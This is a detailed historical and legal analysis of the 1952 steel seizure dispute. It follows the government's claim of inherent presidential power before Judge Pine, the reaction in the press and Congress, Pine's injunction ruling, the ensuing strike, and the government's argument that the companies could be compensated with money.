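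This contradicted what Baldridge had said the day before. If courts could not review whether an emergency existed, Pine could not examine the circumstances and decide that they justified taking a steel mill but not a house. Pine asked him, "Is that your conception of our Government?" Baldridge answered with a general statement that the separation of powers keeps each branch out of the others' business.

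### Past seizures and the burden of proof

The government's one other source of support was the conduct of earlier presidents. On the first day, Baldridge mentioned that presidents had often seized property without a statute. Pine asked for a case in which a court had approved such a seizure, and Baldridge did not know of any. Pine said that a seizure no court had examined was irrelevant, because a man who "reaches in your pocket and steals your wallet" does not make theft lawful by doing it.

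Baldridge went through the examples anyway on the second day. Lincoln had taken over the railway and telegraph lines between Washington and Annapolis, and Woodrow Wilson had seized the Smith & Wesson arms factory. Franklin Roosevelt had used inherent power on at least twelve occasions before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in 1943. Baldridge said that members of Congress had generally assumed in their debates that presidents already had this power, and that some had voted against seizure bills for fear of seeming to restrict it. He acknowledged that "what the Presidency is depends, in important measure, on who is President".

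Pine's comparison with theft was a little unfair, since it assumed that the earlier seizures were illegal, which was the point in dispute. When several presidents have done something openly and Congress has accepted it, that is some evidence of what people understood the Constitution to allow. But here the evidence was thin. Kiendl pointed out that most of the examples came from actual wars. He also quoted Edward Corwin, a scholar the government relied on, who had written that Theodore Roosevelt's own Attorney General advised him that a step he intended to take would be unconstitutional.

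The court decisions that Baldridge cited did not establish the power he claimed. One was an appeals court ruling about the wartime labour board, but Pine recalled that Congress had authorised the action in that case. Wilson said the same was true of all four lower-court cases on the government's list, and that the courts' remarks about the President's constitutional powers had not been necessary to their decisions. Baldridge also cited some cases in which owners had won compensation, which the government returned to in the Supreme Court.

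He then argued that the lack of precedent favored the government. Because the companies were asking for an injunction, he said, they had to prove that the President lacked the power to seize the mills. They had not found one case in which a court had stopped a president from using a power that came from the Constitution rather than a statute.

The companies had to justify their request for an injunction, but the government's memorandum said they needed to show only "a fair chance" of winning at the final hearing, which is much less than proving that a power does not exist. They could also point out that Sawyer had taken their property without naming a law that allowed it. Whether that was enough depended on the reading of Article II. If the President has only the powers that the Constitution and the laws give him, Sawyer had to identify one that allowed the seizure. The companies had to find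 a prohibition only if Baldridge was right that executive power is not limited to a list of specific powers.

Baldridge made a last appeal on the afternoon of 25 April. He said that the procedures Congress had provided were too slow for the night of 8 April, and that it was strange to suggest that nobody in the government had the power to deal with so serious a threat. Pine replied that the country had been through crises before and that its machinery of government had been adequate. He said Baldridge was arguing for expediency. "Well, you might call it that, if you like," Baldridge said. "But we say it is expediency backed by power."

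## The reaction in the press and Congress, and Truman's retreat

Newspapers and members of Congress had been arguing about inherent power for two weeks when Baldridge told Judge Pine that the President's emergency power was unlimited. Truman had made the argument worse on 17 April with a careless answer to a question about seizing newspapers. He then tried to calm it, first with a partial denial and later with a published letter accepting that the Constitution limited his powers.

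### The broadcast and the first replies

Truman (1952), in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, told the country on the night of 8 April that it faced "a grave danger". He said that if steel production stopped, so would production of the shells and bombs going to the soldiers in Korea. He blamed the companies. In the Truman Library's text of the speech, he says that the union had accepted the government's stabilization rules and that the companies had refused to. Past Daily's *April 8 1952 President Truman Issues Executive Order 10340* reproduces his charge that the companies wanted "outrageous prices" and were "recklessly forcing a shutdown of the steel mills".

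Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, replied on national radio and television the following night. At a news conference on 10 April, a reporter said Randall's speech had charged Truman with "a corrupt political deal with the CIO", the federation to which the steelworkers' union belonged (Truman Library, 1952). Truman would not comment. The charge attacked his motives, and it would have damaged him just as much if a statute had plainly allowed the seizure.

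Many editorial writers objected to both the favour shown to the union and the claim of power. On 17 April the *Torrance Herald*, a California paper, printed a page of excerpts from around the country, *How the Nation's Press Views Government's Seizure of Steel* (1952). The *Indianapolis News* wrote that the government had come into the open "frankly and nakedly" as a labour dictatorship. The *Herald* itself called the seizure illegal and compared the constitutional issue to Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 attempt to add justices to the Supreme Court. It probably chose editorials that agreed with it, so the page is poor evidence of how the press as a whole divided.

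*The Charlotte News* was calmer in its editorial of 15 April. It asked whether a president had inherent power to seize an industry in a national emergency and pointed out that critics had also accused Jefferson and Lincoln of exceeding their powers. Its examples included Lincoln's seizure of railways and telegraphs, which Baldridge cited to Pine ten days later.

Opponents of the seizure also advertised. An item in The Oregon Statesman (1952) on 20 April, apparently a paid advertisement, warned that if a president could seize property "to enforce union demands", then property rights, collective bargaining and even the independence of unions were in danger. Truman complained that newspapers gave more attention to the companies' "paid political ads" than to the facts. He also said that most of the letters he had received about steel approved of the seizure, but he gave no figures, and people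 who write to a president after a broadcast are not a cross-section of the public.

### The question about newspapers and radio stations

Truman held his three-hundredth press conference on 17 April. Members of the American Society of Newspaper Editors, in Washington for their convention, joined the usual reporters. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1952), someone asked Truman whether, if he could seize the steel mills under his inherent powers, he could "also seize the newspapers and/or the radio stations".

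Truman replied that "under similar circumstances" the President "has to act for whatever is for the best of the country," and said, "That's the answer to your question."

Asked whether he could seize newspapers, Truman said only that the President must do what is best for the country. To a room full of editors, that sounded like yes, and it made the power sound as if it had no legal limit. He could have ruled out seizing newspapers without weakening his case for seizing the mills, because the First Amendment expressly protects freedom of the press and no clause of the Constitution gives steel mills similar protection. Baldridge later made the power sound just as unlimited when Pine questioned him.

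The rules of the conference made the answer harder to correct. Reporters needed permission to quote the President directly, and Truman gave it only for his opening remarks. The version in Time's *The Answer Man* differs slightly from the official transcript, and a week later a reporter was still asking for a copy of the exact words to show his bosses. When journalists pressed Truman's press secretary, Joseph Short, for a clarification, he called the question "purely academic and hypothetical" and refused to add anything. The next day Truman told a group of visitors, in remarks published by the Truman Library (1952), that he did not know whether he had given the editors "the right answers or not". On Saturday 19 April the society's outgoing president, Alexander Jones of the *Syracuse Herald-Journal*, disputed in his speech at its annual dinner that a president had any such power over the press.

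Truman returned to the subject on the morning of 24 April, less than five hours before Baldridge began his argument in court. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1952), he said there had been "a lot of hooey" about seizing the press and radio, and that the thought of doing so "has never occurred to me". But he did not deny having the power to do so. He said that the President had "very great inherent powers to meet great national emergencies" and could not say in advance how he would use them. When a reporter asked whether his answer of 17 April had been about steel or the press, Truman said he had been answering "to the point of the welfare of the country".

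Another reporter asked if there were any limits on what a president could do in an emergency. "Well, you had better read your history and find out," Truman said. When someone asked for examples, he began with Jefferson's purchase of Louisiana, the annexation of Texas under Tyler, Polk's acquisitions and the purchase of Alaska. These gave little support for seizing the steel mills, because the Senate or Congress as a whole had approved each of them. Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt were better examples, but Truman said only that they had met the emergencies they faced.

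Truman talked loosely at news conferences, and these answers should not be read as a considered legal position. That same morning he said he had once sent Stalin an ultimatum to leave Iran, and a White House spokesman had to explain later in the day that there had been no formal ultimatum. But the answers were public, and Pine was about to consider the president's powers.

One of Truman's remarks on 17 April did support his lawyers. When a reporter said that it was up to Sawyer to decide on the steelworkers' wages, Truman replied that it was not, and that the President had to decide "in the long run". He said this six days before Sawyer wrote the letter that Pine thought might be self-serving.

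### What Congress did

In his message of 9 April, Truman invited Congress to legislate but did not press it to. In the text at the Truman Library, he lists what Congress might prefer to government operation: a large price increase, an attempt to force the steelworkers to keep working without a contract, or a shutdown. He made clear that he thought all three unwise. He said a law setting the terms of government operation "might be very desirable", but he did not think immediate action was essential. If Congress did nothing, he would keep the mills running and continue to seek a settlement.

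The Senate sent the message to its Committee on Labor and Public Welfare. The Congressional Record (1952) shows that Senator Wayne Morse introduced a bill the same day to change how the Taft-Hartley Act dealt with disputes in vital industries. At the news conference on 24 April, a reporter asked Truman about a Morse bill that would recognise a president's emergency powers but require Congress to ratify their use in some form. Truman said he could not comment on legislation until it reached his desk. He had promised on 9 April to cooperate in developing proposals, and this one might have given him the authority he lacked.

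The first formal protest came from Truman's own party on 9 April, when Representative Burr Harrison, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a resolution condemning the seizure as "without authority in law". The Congressional Research Service's *Resolutions to Censure the President* (2021) identifies it as the first known attempt to reprimand a president by concurrent resolution, a statement of opinion that both houses must adopt but that lacks the force of law. The House Judiciary Committee received the resolution and took no further action.

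Calls for impeachment followed two weeks later, all of them from Republicans. Stathis and Huckabee (1998), in *Congressional Resolutions on Presidential Impeachment*, give the sequence:

- **22 April.** Noah Mason of Illinois calls for immediate impeachment proceedings over the seizure. Robert Hale of Maine introduces a resolution directing the Judiciary Committee to investigate Truman's conduct.
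- **23 April.** George Bender of Ohio proposes a select committee to consider whether the House should impeach.
- **24 April.** Thomas Werdel of California argues in a speech that the seizure was unconstitutional and warranted impeachment.
- **28 April.** Paul Shafer of Michigan introduces a resolution to impeach Truman outright.

No committee acted on any of the resolutions, although Shafer demanded action on 1 May and again called for impeachment on 17 June. Steel was only the first of his six charges. The others included sending troops to Korea under United Nations command, dismissing General MacArthur and withholding information from Congress, so his resolution reflected older quarrels with Truman as much as the seizure of the mills. Mason's speech, headed "What Are Inherent Powers?—Where Do They Lead?" in the record, is better evidence of the reaction to the seizure itself. He gave it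 two days before Baldridge said anything about unlimited power.

Other members wanted an explanation. The Congressional Record (1952) lists a resolution by Representative Ellsworth asking Truman to tell the House why he had not used the emergency provisions of the Taft-Hartley Act, and another by Representative Miller of New York for an investigation of the seizure. Ellsworth's question concerned Truman's choice of method, so a member could ask it without having a view on inherent power.

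The Senate came closest to acting when it considered a supplementary spending bill. Several proposed amendments would have restricted the use of the money for operating the mills under Truman's order. Truman objected in a letter of 21 April to Vice President Alben Barkley, who presided over the Senate (Truman Library, 1952). He wrote that Congress was free to reject what he had done, but that it should not follow "a course of negation". If it told him what not to do, it should also pass a law to keep the mills running. He warned that the outcome of a Communist offensive in Korea that spring might depend on steel.

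Senator William Knowland and other Republicans wanted to forbid the use of federal funds for the seizure. To add the ban to a bill before the Senate, they needed a two-thirds majority to suspend the rules. *The Charlotte News* reported that 47 senators voted for the suspension and 29 against. Eleven Democrats joined 36 Republicans in favour, and no Republican voted no. The motion would have passed if four of its opponents had voted for it. The ban would probably have had little practical effect, because the companies were still paying for production out of their own revenue. It would have mattered much more in court, where the companies could have cited an act of Congress against the seizure if the House had agreed and the bill had become law.

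### Whether Congress consented by doing nothing

Congress passed no legislation on the seizure before Judge Pine ruled, and Truman cited its inaction in his defense. "I have asked them twice to give me advice," he told reporters on 24 April, adding that he had heard back only that he had done wrong and ought to be impeached.

This inaction could reasonably be read as consent. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the day after he ordered it, told members what he would do if they did not act, and wrote again twelve days later. Congress had the power to end the seizure or set conditions on it. Its failure to do either could mean that most members preferred government operation to a strike, whatever they said in speeches. Chief Justice Vinson later relied on Truman's messages in his dissent.

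But Congress makes law by passing bills, and it can fail to pass one for many reasons. Members may disagree about the alternative, or prefer to wait for a court to decide, as a court was about to do here. They may also expect a veto, and Congress would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override one from Truman. If silence counts as consent, a president can take a power that Congress never granted and keep it with the support of little more than a third of one house. Truman had also told Congress that it did not need to act at once, which makes it harder to infer consent from three weeks of delay.

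The Senate's vote on the spending bill is the best evidence that Congress did not consent to the seizure. Most of the senators who voted were willing to cut off money for it, but they fell short of the two-thirds majority that the rules required.

On 10 June, after the Supreme Court's decision, Truman spoke to both houses of Congress and reminded them that he had promised in April to carry on if they did not act (Truman Library, 1952). That day the Senate rejected a proposal along the lines he recommended by 47 votes to 32, according to the Truman Library's *President Truman's Special Message* (1952). It turned down two other seizure proposals and then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act. By June the Court had ruled and the steelworkers were on strike again, so the votes do not prove what senators would have done in April, but they make it hard to believe that the Senate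 had quietly approved of the seizure all along.

### The letter to Charles Jones

On Sunday 27 April, two days after the hearing before Pine ended, Truman answered a critic, Charles S. Jones, in a letter that he made public. Jones was a First World War aviator who ran an aeronautics school in New York. The White House chose Jones's letter as representative of the mail disapproving of the broadcast.

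Jones had asked five questions, about the companies' profits, the union shop, the Taft-Hartley Act, the appointment of the Wage Stabilization Board's public members, and whether the Board had offered the union more than it demanded. None was about the President's constitutional powers. If Jones was typical, many people who disliked the seizure were angry because they thought Truman had sided with the union or had his facts wrong. But he may not have been typical, because the White House selected his letter and had good reason to prefer questions about wages and profits to questions about dictatorship.

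The mood in Congress was more mixed. May Craig, a reporter who covered the Capitol, told Truman on 24 April that members dreaded the precedent of moving from written law to "unwritten or inherent powers," an objection that would have applied to almost any seizure without a statute. She had also heard them say in the corridors that he could have gained 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, which called into question whether this seizure was necessary.

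Truman dealt with Jones's questions and then turned to the Constitution, which Jones had not asked about. In the letter, published by the Truman Library (1952), he wrote that his powers came from the Constitution and were "limited, of course, by the provisions of the Constitution", especially those protecting individual rights. He added that the courts were examining the legal problems, "as is proper".

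On the morning of 24 April, Truman told a reporter to look in the history books for the limits of his power. That afternoon, Baldridge denied the courts any say over whether there was an emergency. Three days later, Truman took it for granted that his power had limits and welcomed the courts' attention. He did not mention Baldridge, but he probably added the passage to answer the alarm over what he and his lawyers had said.

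The legal position changed much less. Truman still claimed that he had the power to seize the mills and a duty to use it, and he was sure that the Constitution did not require him to let them close. He did not say which constitutional provision limited a seizure of this kind, and the government's memorandum to Pine had already made the same general concession in a footnote. Truman also did not withdraw the argument that a court could not issue an injunction against Sawyer, so on the government's theory, a judge who accepted the whole letter still could not return the mills to the companies.

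The letter came two days before Pine's ruling, early enough for him to have read it in a newspaper. But it was addressed to a private citizen, not submitted to the court. It withdrew nothing that Baldridge had said in court, and the companies' lawyers had no occasion to answer it. After the ruling, Truman stopped explaining himself. He opened his 1 May news conference by telling reporters that he would not answer any questions about steel (Truman, 1952, *The President's News Conference*).

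## 29 April: Judge Pine's ruling

On Tuesday 29 April, Pine announced that he would grant the injunctions. He ruled that Sawyer had no legal authority to hold the mills, because the President had none to give him. Pine denied that the President had any inherent power, although he could have rejected only the unlimited emergency power that Baldridge had claimed.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Pine (1952) said that the merits of the wage dispute were not before him, and that Judge Holtzoff's refusal of restraining orders on 9 April did not settle the question because the cases had changed materially since then. He said he would first decide the "fundamental issue" of whether any law authorised the seizure.

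### The search for a source of power

No act of Congress authorised the seizure, and Baldridge had not claimed that one did. Pine found that no clause in the Constitution expressly allowed it and no granted power reasonably implied it. The only remaining basis was what the government called the President's "broad residuum of power", or inherent power.

Pine objected to inherent power on the ground that the federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, so the presidency, as one of its branches, has limited powers too. In a footnote he cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves all undelegated powers to the states or the people. On this reasoning, the President could have a "residuum" of power only if Article II granted one.

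He then listed the parts of Article II that might give the President the power he claimed: the Vesting Clause, the President's oath, the Commander-in-Chief Clause and the Take Care Clause. Pine wrote that they did so "neither singly nor in the aggregate". By including "in the aggregate", he rejected the combined-powers argument that the government would later make in the Supreme Court.

This is the weakest part of the opinion, because Pine gave almost no reasons. He thought merely listing the clauses showed the "utter fallacy" of the government's claim. He accepted that presidents have implied powers, but he did not explain why commanding an army fighting in Korea could not imply a power to keep it supplied with steel. He said only that the power to provide for the common defence belonged to Congress. The words he quoted come from the clause on taxation, which the Supreme Court has treated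 as a power to tax and spend, so they do little to settle who may seize a steel mill.

Pine based his general rule on William Howard Taft's 1916 book *Our Chief Magistrate and His Powers*. Taft had written that a president may use only powers that are specifically granted or fairly implied in a specific grant. "I stand on that as a correct statement of the law," Pine wrote. Pine did not think Taft had changed his mind in *Myers*, because control over the officials who carry out the laws is a power that Article II grants. He also accepted the companies' overstated reading of *Humphrey's Executor*.

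Solicitor General Perlman (1952) had a good reply in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court. He pointed out that Taft himself had acted without a statute as President, and that the Court had upheld him in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). But Taft had withdrawn public oil lands from private claims. The government already owned that land, whereas it did not own the steel mills.

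### The precedents and the stewardship theory

Pine reviewed the cases the government cited and found that none supported an inherent power to seize property. Several involved statutes. The Supreme Court had based its decisions in *In re Neagle* and *In re Debs* (1895) on the President's express duty to see that the laws are carried out. *Debs* arose from President Cleveland's use of troops in a railway strike. The Court had upheld Lincoln's blockade of southern ports in the *Prize Cases* (1863) because a state of war existed, but the government did not claim that one existed in 1952.

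*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) was the closest precedent. The government had seized a coal mine during the Second World War without a statute authorizing it, and the owner had won compensation. Pine noted that nobody in that case had disputed the legality of the seizure. The court could therefore order compensation without deciding whether the President had the power to seize the mine.

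Pine also rejected earlier presidential seizures as precedent. He described the government's theory as being that "several repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts sanctify those committed thereafter," and wrote, "I disagree." One sentence earlier he had called the same acts only "apparently unauthorized by law," and he did not explain why he then called them "illegal."

Perlman objected that Pine had dismissed more than a century of precedent. He cited *Midwest Oil* again, this time because the Supreme Court in that case had given weight to a long practice that Congress had not stopped. This was a serious objection to Pine's view that repetition proves nothing. But Perlman weakened it by suggesting that Pine had also condemned the Louisiana Purchase and the Emancipation Proclamation, although Pine was writing about seizures.

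The U.S. Supreme Court majority was more careful in June. It held that Congress kept its exclusive power to make laws even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without congressional authority. The majority could therefore rule against Truman without deciding whether Lincoln, Wilson and Roosevelt had broken the law.

The government had also claimed that the President had something like eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. Pine replied that this power belongs to Congress. He quoted *Hooe v. United States* (1910), in which the Supreme Court said an officer who takes property without authority from Congress does not act for the government. The government's examples concerned property that armies had taken or destroyed during military operations, and Pine thought they were irrelevant to steel mills in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

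Pine considered Theodore Roosevelt's stewardship theory the only real support for the government's position. He expressed "all due deference" to Roosevelt but said a "government of laws and not of men" was constantly at war with such a theory.

Pine ended his discussion of presidential power by quoting the government's lawyers. They had written that they could not see how Article II limited the "Presidential power to meet all emergencies", and that no court could review the finding of an emergency. Pine said that this "spells a form of government alien to our Constitutional government of limited powers". He held that Sawyer's acts were illegal.

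### Sawyer as defendant, and the harm of a strike

Pine rejected in one paragraph the argument that an injunction against Sawyer was really one against the President. The companies had not sued Truman, and Pine agreed with them that *United States v. Lee* and *Williams v. Fanning* allowed a suit against Sawyer alone.

Pine then turned to the question that Baldridge had wanted him to decide first, whether an injunction would do more harm than the seizure. He doubted that he had to weigh the harms, because he had reached a "fixed conclusion" that the seizure was illegal, and no facts that either side could prove at a trial would change it. But he weighed the harms in case the law required it.

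Pine was unwilling to assume that the disaster the government predicted would happen. He reasoned that it would happen only if the union went on strike despite the damage to national defence, the Taft-Hartley Act, which the government had not tried, proved inadequate, and Congress then failed to pass a law to deal with the emergency.

Pine also wrote that a strike, "with all its awful results", would injure the public less than "a timorous judicial recognition" that the claim to unlimited executive power had some basis. He said this recognition would undermine public confidence in constitutional government.

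This comparison has two problems. A court's acceptance of the President's claim harms the public only if the claim is wrong, so Pine counted his constitutional conclusion a second time, as a harm. Also, a judge can refuse a preliminary injunction without accepting the other side's legal theory. Pine could have said he thought the seizure was illegal but a wartime steel strike was too dangerous to risk before a full trial.

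Pine had found the limited order that Kiendl requested for U.S. Steel illogical at the hearing, and he refused to grant it. But he let the company return to its original request for a full injunction. The U.S. Supreme Court record lists the company's successful motion to do so.

### Whether Pine misunderstood the government

In May, the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that Pine had "misconceived" their contentions. Perlman had already written in his petition of 2 May, "We, of course, do not contend that the President has 'unlimited and unrestrained' power." He also denied arguing from expediency in any sense.

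The transcript supports Pine, since Baldridge had accepted "unlimited" as a description of the President's power and "expediency" as a description of his own argument. The government could point to the concession in a footnote to its original memorandum, but Baldridge had not cited it when Pine pressed him for a limit.

The government sent Pine a correction, but he received it only on 29 April, the day he ruled and four days after the argument ended. In this supplemental memorandum, its lawyers said they claimed only that the President had the power and duty to act "in a grave national emergency such as existed here". Pine answered in a footnote that this applied the government's general claim to the steel case but did not change it. He thought the government had to make the general claim to defend the seizure.

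Pine was right that the new wording changed little, because confining the President's power to grave emergencies does not limit it much if he alone decides whether an emergency is grave. But Pine wrongly thought that the government had to claim such broad power. It could have defended a temporary power to keep defence plants running until Congress acted, and left courts free to check whether the emergency was real.

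Perlman moved towards that position in his petition. He stressed that the seizure was temporary, that the President had to pay just compensation, and that the President could not violate the First or Fourth Amendment. He also said the Supreme Court could "easily ascertain" from the undisputed affidavits that there was an emergency. This was a better case than Baldridge's, but the government had not yet made it to Pine, so he could hardly have misconceived it.

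Perlman's complaint about procedure was stronger. Courts should avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, and he argued that this rule applies with particular force to preliminary injunctions. He accused Pine of "reversing proper procedure" by ruling on the Constitution first and then using that ruling to decide the question of harm. Pine had openly chosen this sequence, and his comparison between a strike and judicial timidity depended on it, though his doubts about whether a strike would be disastrous were independent of it.

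The government had made it harder for Pine to wait by opposing Kiendl's limited order and refusing to promise that wages would stay unchanged. Pine noted that it had also opposed an early trial. If he had simply denied the injunctions, Sawyer could have raised wages before any court ruled on the seizure. But there was a middle course, which the Supreme Court took on 3 May when it left Sawyer in possession of the mills but stopped him from changing wages on his own.

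### How much the ruling owed to Baldridge's claim

The breadth of the government's claim explains the tone of Pine's opinion and much of its emphasis. Baldridge had barely developed any narrower argument, so Pine spent most of the opinion on whether a president can have power without a specific source. He could quote the government's memorandum to show what accepting such a power would mean.

Pine could have ruled for the companies on a narrower ground. Tuttle and colleagues stressed that by 8 April Congress had been in session for months. Pine could have held that Truman could not seize an industry while Congress was sitting and the Taft-Hartley Act was available, and left open what a president may do when Congress cannot meet. Most of the justices later avoided a position as absolute as his.

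Later praise for the ruling can obscure this difference. Time called the Supreme Court's decision "a full victory" for Pine, and Milestone Documents says the Court affirmed his ruling that the President has no undefined, unlimited inherent power. The Court did uphold his injunction, but a higher court can uphold a judge's order without adopting all of his reasons.

The political scientist Glendon Schubert defended Truman's position after the case. In *The Steel Case*, Schubert (1953) criticized mainly the Supreme Court. He argued that the majority trusted Congress with the power to seize property because it has many members, and distrusted the President because he is one man. He regarded this as an eighteenth-century theory that no longer fitted American government.

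His criticism applies to only part of Pine's opinion. Pine's main argument was about which branch the Constitution had authorised to act, and a judge can reach the same conclusion without thinking Congress wiser or more responsible than the President. But when Pine weighed the harm of a strike, he relied on Congress to pass a suitable law in time, and he cited no evidence that it would.

Perlman likewise accused Pine of applying "immutable" principles without regard to the country's needs. He contrasted Pine with Charles Amidon, a federal judge in North Dakota who had refused "to strip the Governor of his power to protect society" during a crisis that threatened lives. Amidon's decision is an example of judicial caution in an emergency, but it is weak support for presidential power, because a state government has a general power to protect public safety, whereas the federal government has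 only the powers that the Constitution gives it.

### The walkout

The steelworkers' union called a strike fifteen minutes after Pine filed his opinion. By midnight, according to Perlman, about 650,000 workers had walked out of plants that made 95 per cent of the country's steel.

The strike therefore began on 29 April. The *Brief for Petitioner* gives that date in its opening pages but later puts the start on 30 April, fifteen minutes after Pine's "order". The government's lawyers had apparently confused the opinion with the formal injunctions, which Pine signed the day after the opinion. No court order yet required Sawyer to give up the mills when the workers walked out.

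Perlman thought the union had struck because Pine's opinion implied that the steelworkers were no longer government employees. As long as the seizure was valid, the government could argue that they had a legal duty not to strike. The walkout showed that Pine had been too hopeful when he doubted there would be a strike. His other two assumptions went untested because the government did not use the Taft-Hartley Act and Congress had no time to respond.

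On 30 April the Court of Appeals suspended Pine's injunctions by five votes to four, as Schubert records, and Sawyer kept the mills. The union called off the strike on 2 May. Several of the large companies at first refused to restart production without a promise of no more interruptions, according to the *Brief for Petitioner*, but soon agreed to resume full operations on 3 May.

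## The argument that money was remedy enough

The government had much more success with its argument about remedies than with its claim of inherent power. Its lawyers argued that a court should refuse an injunction because the companies could sue for any losses the seizure caused. This argument succeeded before Judge Holtzoff and again in the Court of Appeals, and Sawyer still held the mills when the Supreme Court ruled.

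### The government's early successes

Youngstown, Republic and Bethlehem asked for temporary restraining orders the morning after the seizure, and Judge Holtzoff refused them the same day. He decided the motions on the balance of the equities rather than on whether the seizure was lawful. He also thought an order against Sawyer would in effect be an order against the President.

The companies could show little injury on 9 April because Sawyer had not yet announced any change in wages, but he had done so by the time Pine heard the case.

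Pine rejected the government's argument, finding that the companies' damage was irreparable and that money would be inadequate, but he did not say which facts had persuaded him. The government's lawyers later complained to the Supreme Court about this "bare statement". Their complaint was fair, because the rest of the dispute over remedies depended on those facts.

When Pine signed the injunctions on 30 April, he had to set a bond, the security a plaintiff posts in case an injunction turns out to be wrong. Baldridge said the possible damages were "incalculable" because a strike would stop weapons production. Pine asked, "To Mr. Sawyer personally?" A bond protects only the defendant, and Sawyer would not lose even his salary, so Pine set it at $100.

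The Court of Appeals took the harm to the public more seriously. All nine judges sat, and five suspended the injunctions that day. In an opinion filed on 2 May, the five said there was "at least a serious question" whether Pine had been right about the law. They quoted *United States v. Russell* (1871), in which the Supreme Court said an officer may take private property in an extreme public emergency if he can prove the emergency and the government pays in full.

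The five judges then relied on *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a case about wartime price controls. The Supreme Court had said that a judge may withhold a preliminary injunction that would harm the public in a way a bond could not compensate, even if the delay is hard on the plaintiff. Defence officials had sworn that the country needed uninterrupted steel production, whereas the companies risked losing money, which the government had conceded it would have to repay. The judges therefore thought the mills should stay under Sawyer's control for the time being.

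This was a limited victory for the government. The judges did not hold that the seizure was lawful, and they treated the emergency as something the government had to prove, although Baldridge had told Pine that no court could review it. *Yakus* was also a doubtful precedent, because Congress had barred courts from suspending the price regulations in that case while someone challenged them, whereas no act of Congress protected the steel seizure from an injunction.

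The other four judges said the government had made "no showing whatever" to justify a stay. On 1 May the companies asked the court to forbid wage changes while the stay lasted. The same four would have granted the request, but the majority refused, so Sawyer was still free to raise wages.

### The Supreme Court's stay and the White House talks

The Supreme Court took away that freedom two days later by barring any wage change without the consent of both sides. Justices Burton and Frankfurter voted against taking the case so early because they thought a sound decision mattered more than a quick one.

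The order came on the first day of Truman's new talks at the White House and, as Feller recalled, left the companies with little reason to hurry. It also meant the union could no longer expect the government to grant what the companies refused. According to the *Brief for Petitioner*, the talks formally continued until they collapsed on the afternoon of Sunday 4 May. The government's lawyers did not blame the order, but Feller's explanation fits both sides' bargaining positions.

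Baldridge had predicted something like this on 25 April, when he told Pine that if a court froze wages, the industry could "sit the situation out indefinitely". The government's argument about remedies was therefore also about bargaining, because as long as the companies could only sue for money later, Sawyer could use the prospect of a wage increase to press them to settle.

### Whether the companies could sue for compensation

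The government's lawyers made the full argument in the first part of their Supreme Court brief. They repeated Perlman's complaint that Pine had ruled on the constitutional question first, then argued that the companies had an adequate remedy at law, that they had shown no irreparable injury, and that an injunction would in any event hurt the public more than the seizure hurt the companies. If the justices accepted any of these points, they could reverse Pine without ruling on the President's power.

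The remedy at law was a suit for money against the United States in the Court of Claims, where owners had long been able to recover just compensation when the government took their property. The companies replied that this court paid only for authorised takings, so they might have no claim if Truman had no power to seize the mills.

The government's best answer was *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932). Kincaid, a landowner, tried to stop the Secretary of War from building flood-control works on the Mississippi that would flood his land. He argued that the government first had to begin condemnation proceedings, the usual court process for taking land, and deposit money for him. The Supreme Court refused the injunction because Congress had authorised the taking, so Kincaid could sue for compensation even if officials had skipped a step.

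The lawyers argued that Truman had likewise only skipped a step. The Defense Production Act let him acquire plants that he considered necessary for national defence, so Congress had authorised "a taking by the President", though it had not provided for this method. They even said that he had "undoubted statutory power" to take the mills for temporary use. This was surprising, since Baldridge had told Pine that the government was not relying on any statute. The lawyers made the claim only to show that the Court of Claims would hear the companies' suits.

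The comparison with Kincaid was weak. He complained only that the government had not paid him, which a suit for payment would cure, while the steel companies complained that the President had no right to take their mills at any price. The step Truman skipped was also important. The Act required the government to go to court and deposit its estimate of the compensation before it could make an owner give up a plant. The lawyers called this procedure too cumbersome for the crisis, but acknowledged in a footnote that the Justice Department had proposed it. Congress had adopted it only the year before.

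As a fallback, the lawyers suggested that the Court of Claims might pay even for an unauthorised taking. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court awarded compensation to a landowner whose property lay under the path of low-flying military aircraft, without asking whether anyone had authorised the flights. The Court of Claims had also said that the government could not keep what it had taken and avoid paying by denying its own authority. But the Supreme Court had never overruled *Hooe v. United States*, the decision Pine had quoted on officers who take property without authority, so the lawyers could say only that the newer cases showed a "tendency" in their favour.

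The government's lawyers also pointed out that the Court of Claims could hear claims "founded upon any regulation of an executive department", and that Congress had not said the regulation must be valid. On this reading, the companies could sue under Executive Order 10340 even if it was unconstitutional. But an order signed by the President is not obviously a department's regulation, and the lawyers cited no case in which an owner had won compensation on this basis.

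### The promise not to object

The lawyers tried to avoid these difficulties by formally conceding in three courts that the companies could sue for compensation and that the government would not object to the Court of Claims' jurisdiction. They said this should be enough as a practical matter.

The promise had some value, since the companies would hardly argue against their own claims and nobody else would have a reason to raise the problem. If a later administration broke the promise, the lawyers expected the courts to respond as Justice Holmes had in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931). Holmes wrote "The doubt is rather late" after the government, when asked to pay for what the War Department had requisitioned during the First World War, questioned its own authority to take it.

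But a court must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction, whatever the parties agree. The government's lawyers relied on this rule elsewhere in the same brief. They reminded the justices that a court may raise a defect in jurisdiction on its own, to show that the Supreme Court had tacitly approved compensation for an unauthorised seizure in the Pewee Coal case. The judges of the Court of Claims could have raised such a defect in the steel companies' suits, despite the government's promise. Holmes's words also supported the government less than they seemed to, because he went on to name a statute that had authorised the requisition.

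The companies answered with *Land v. Dollar* (1947), a dispute over shipping company shares held by federal officials. The Supreme Court had said that when officials unlawfully seize or hold a person's property, the owner may go to an ordinary court to get it back and "is not relegated to the Court of Claims". The companies wanted Sawyer to give up control of their mills, even if the government would pay a fair price for using them.

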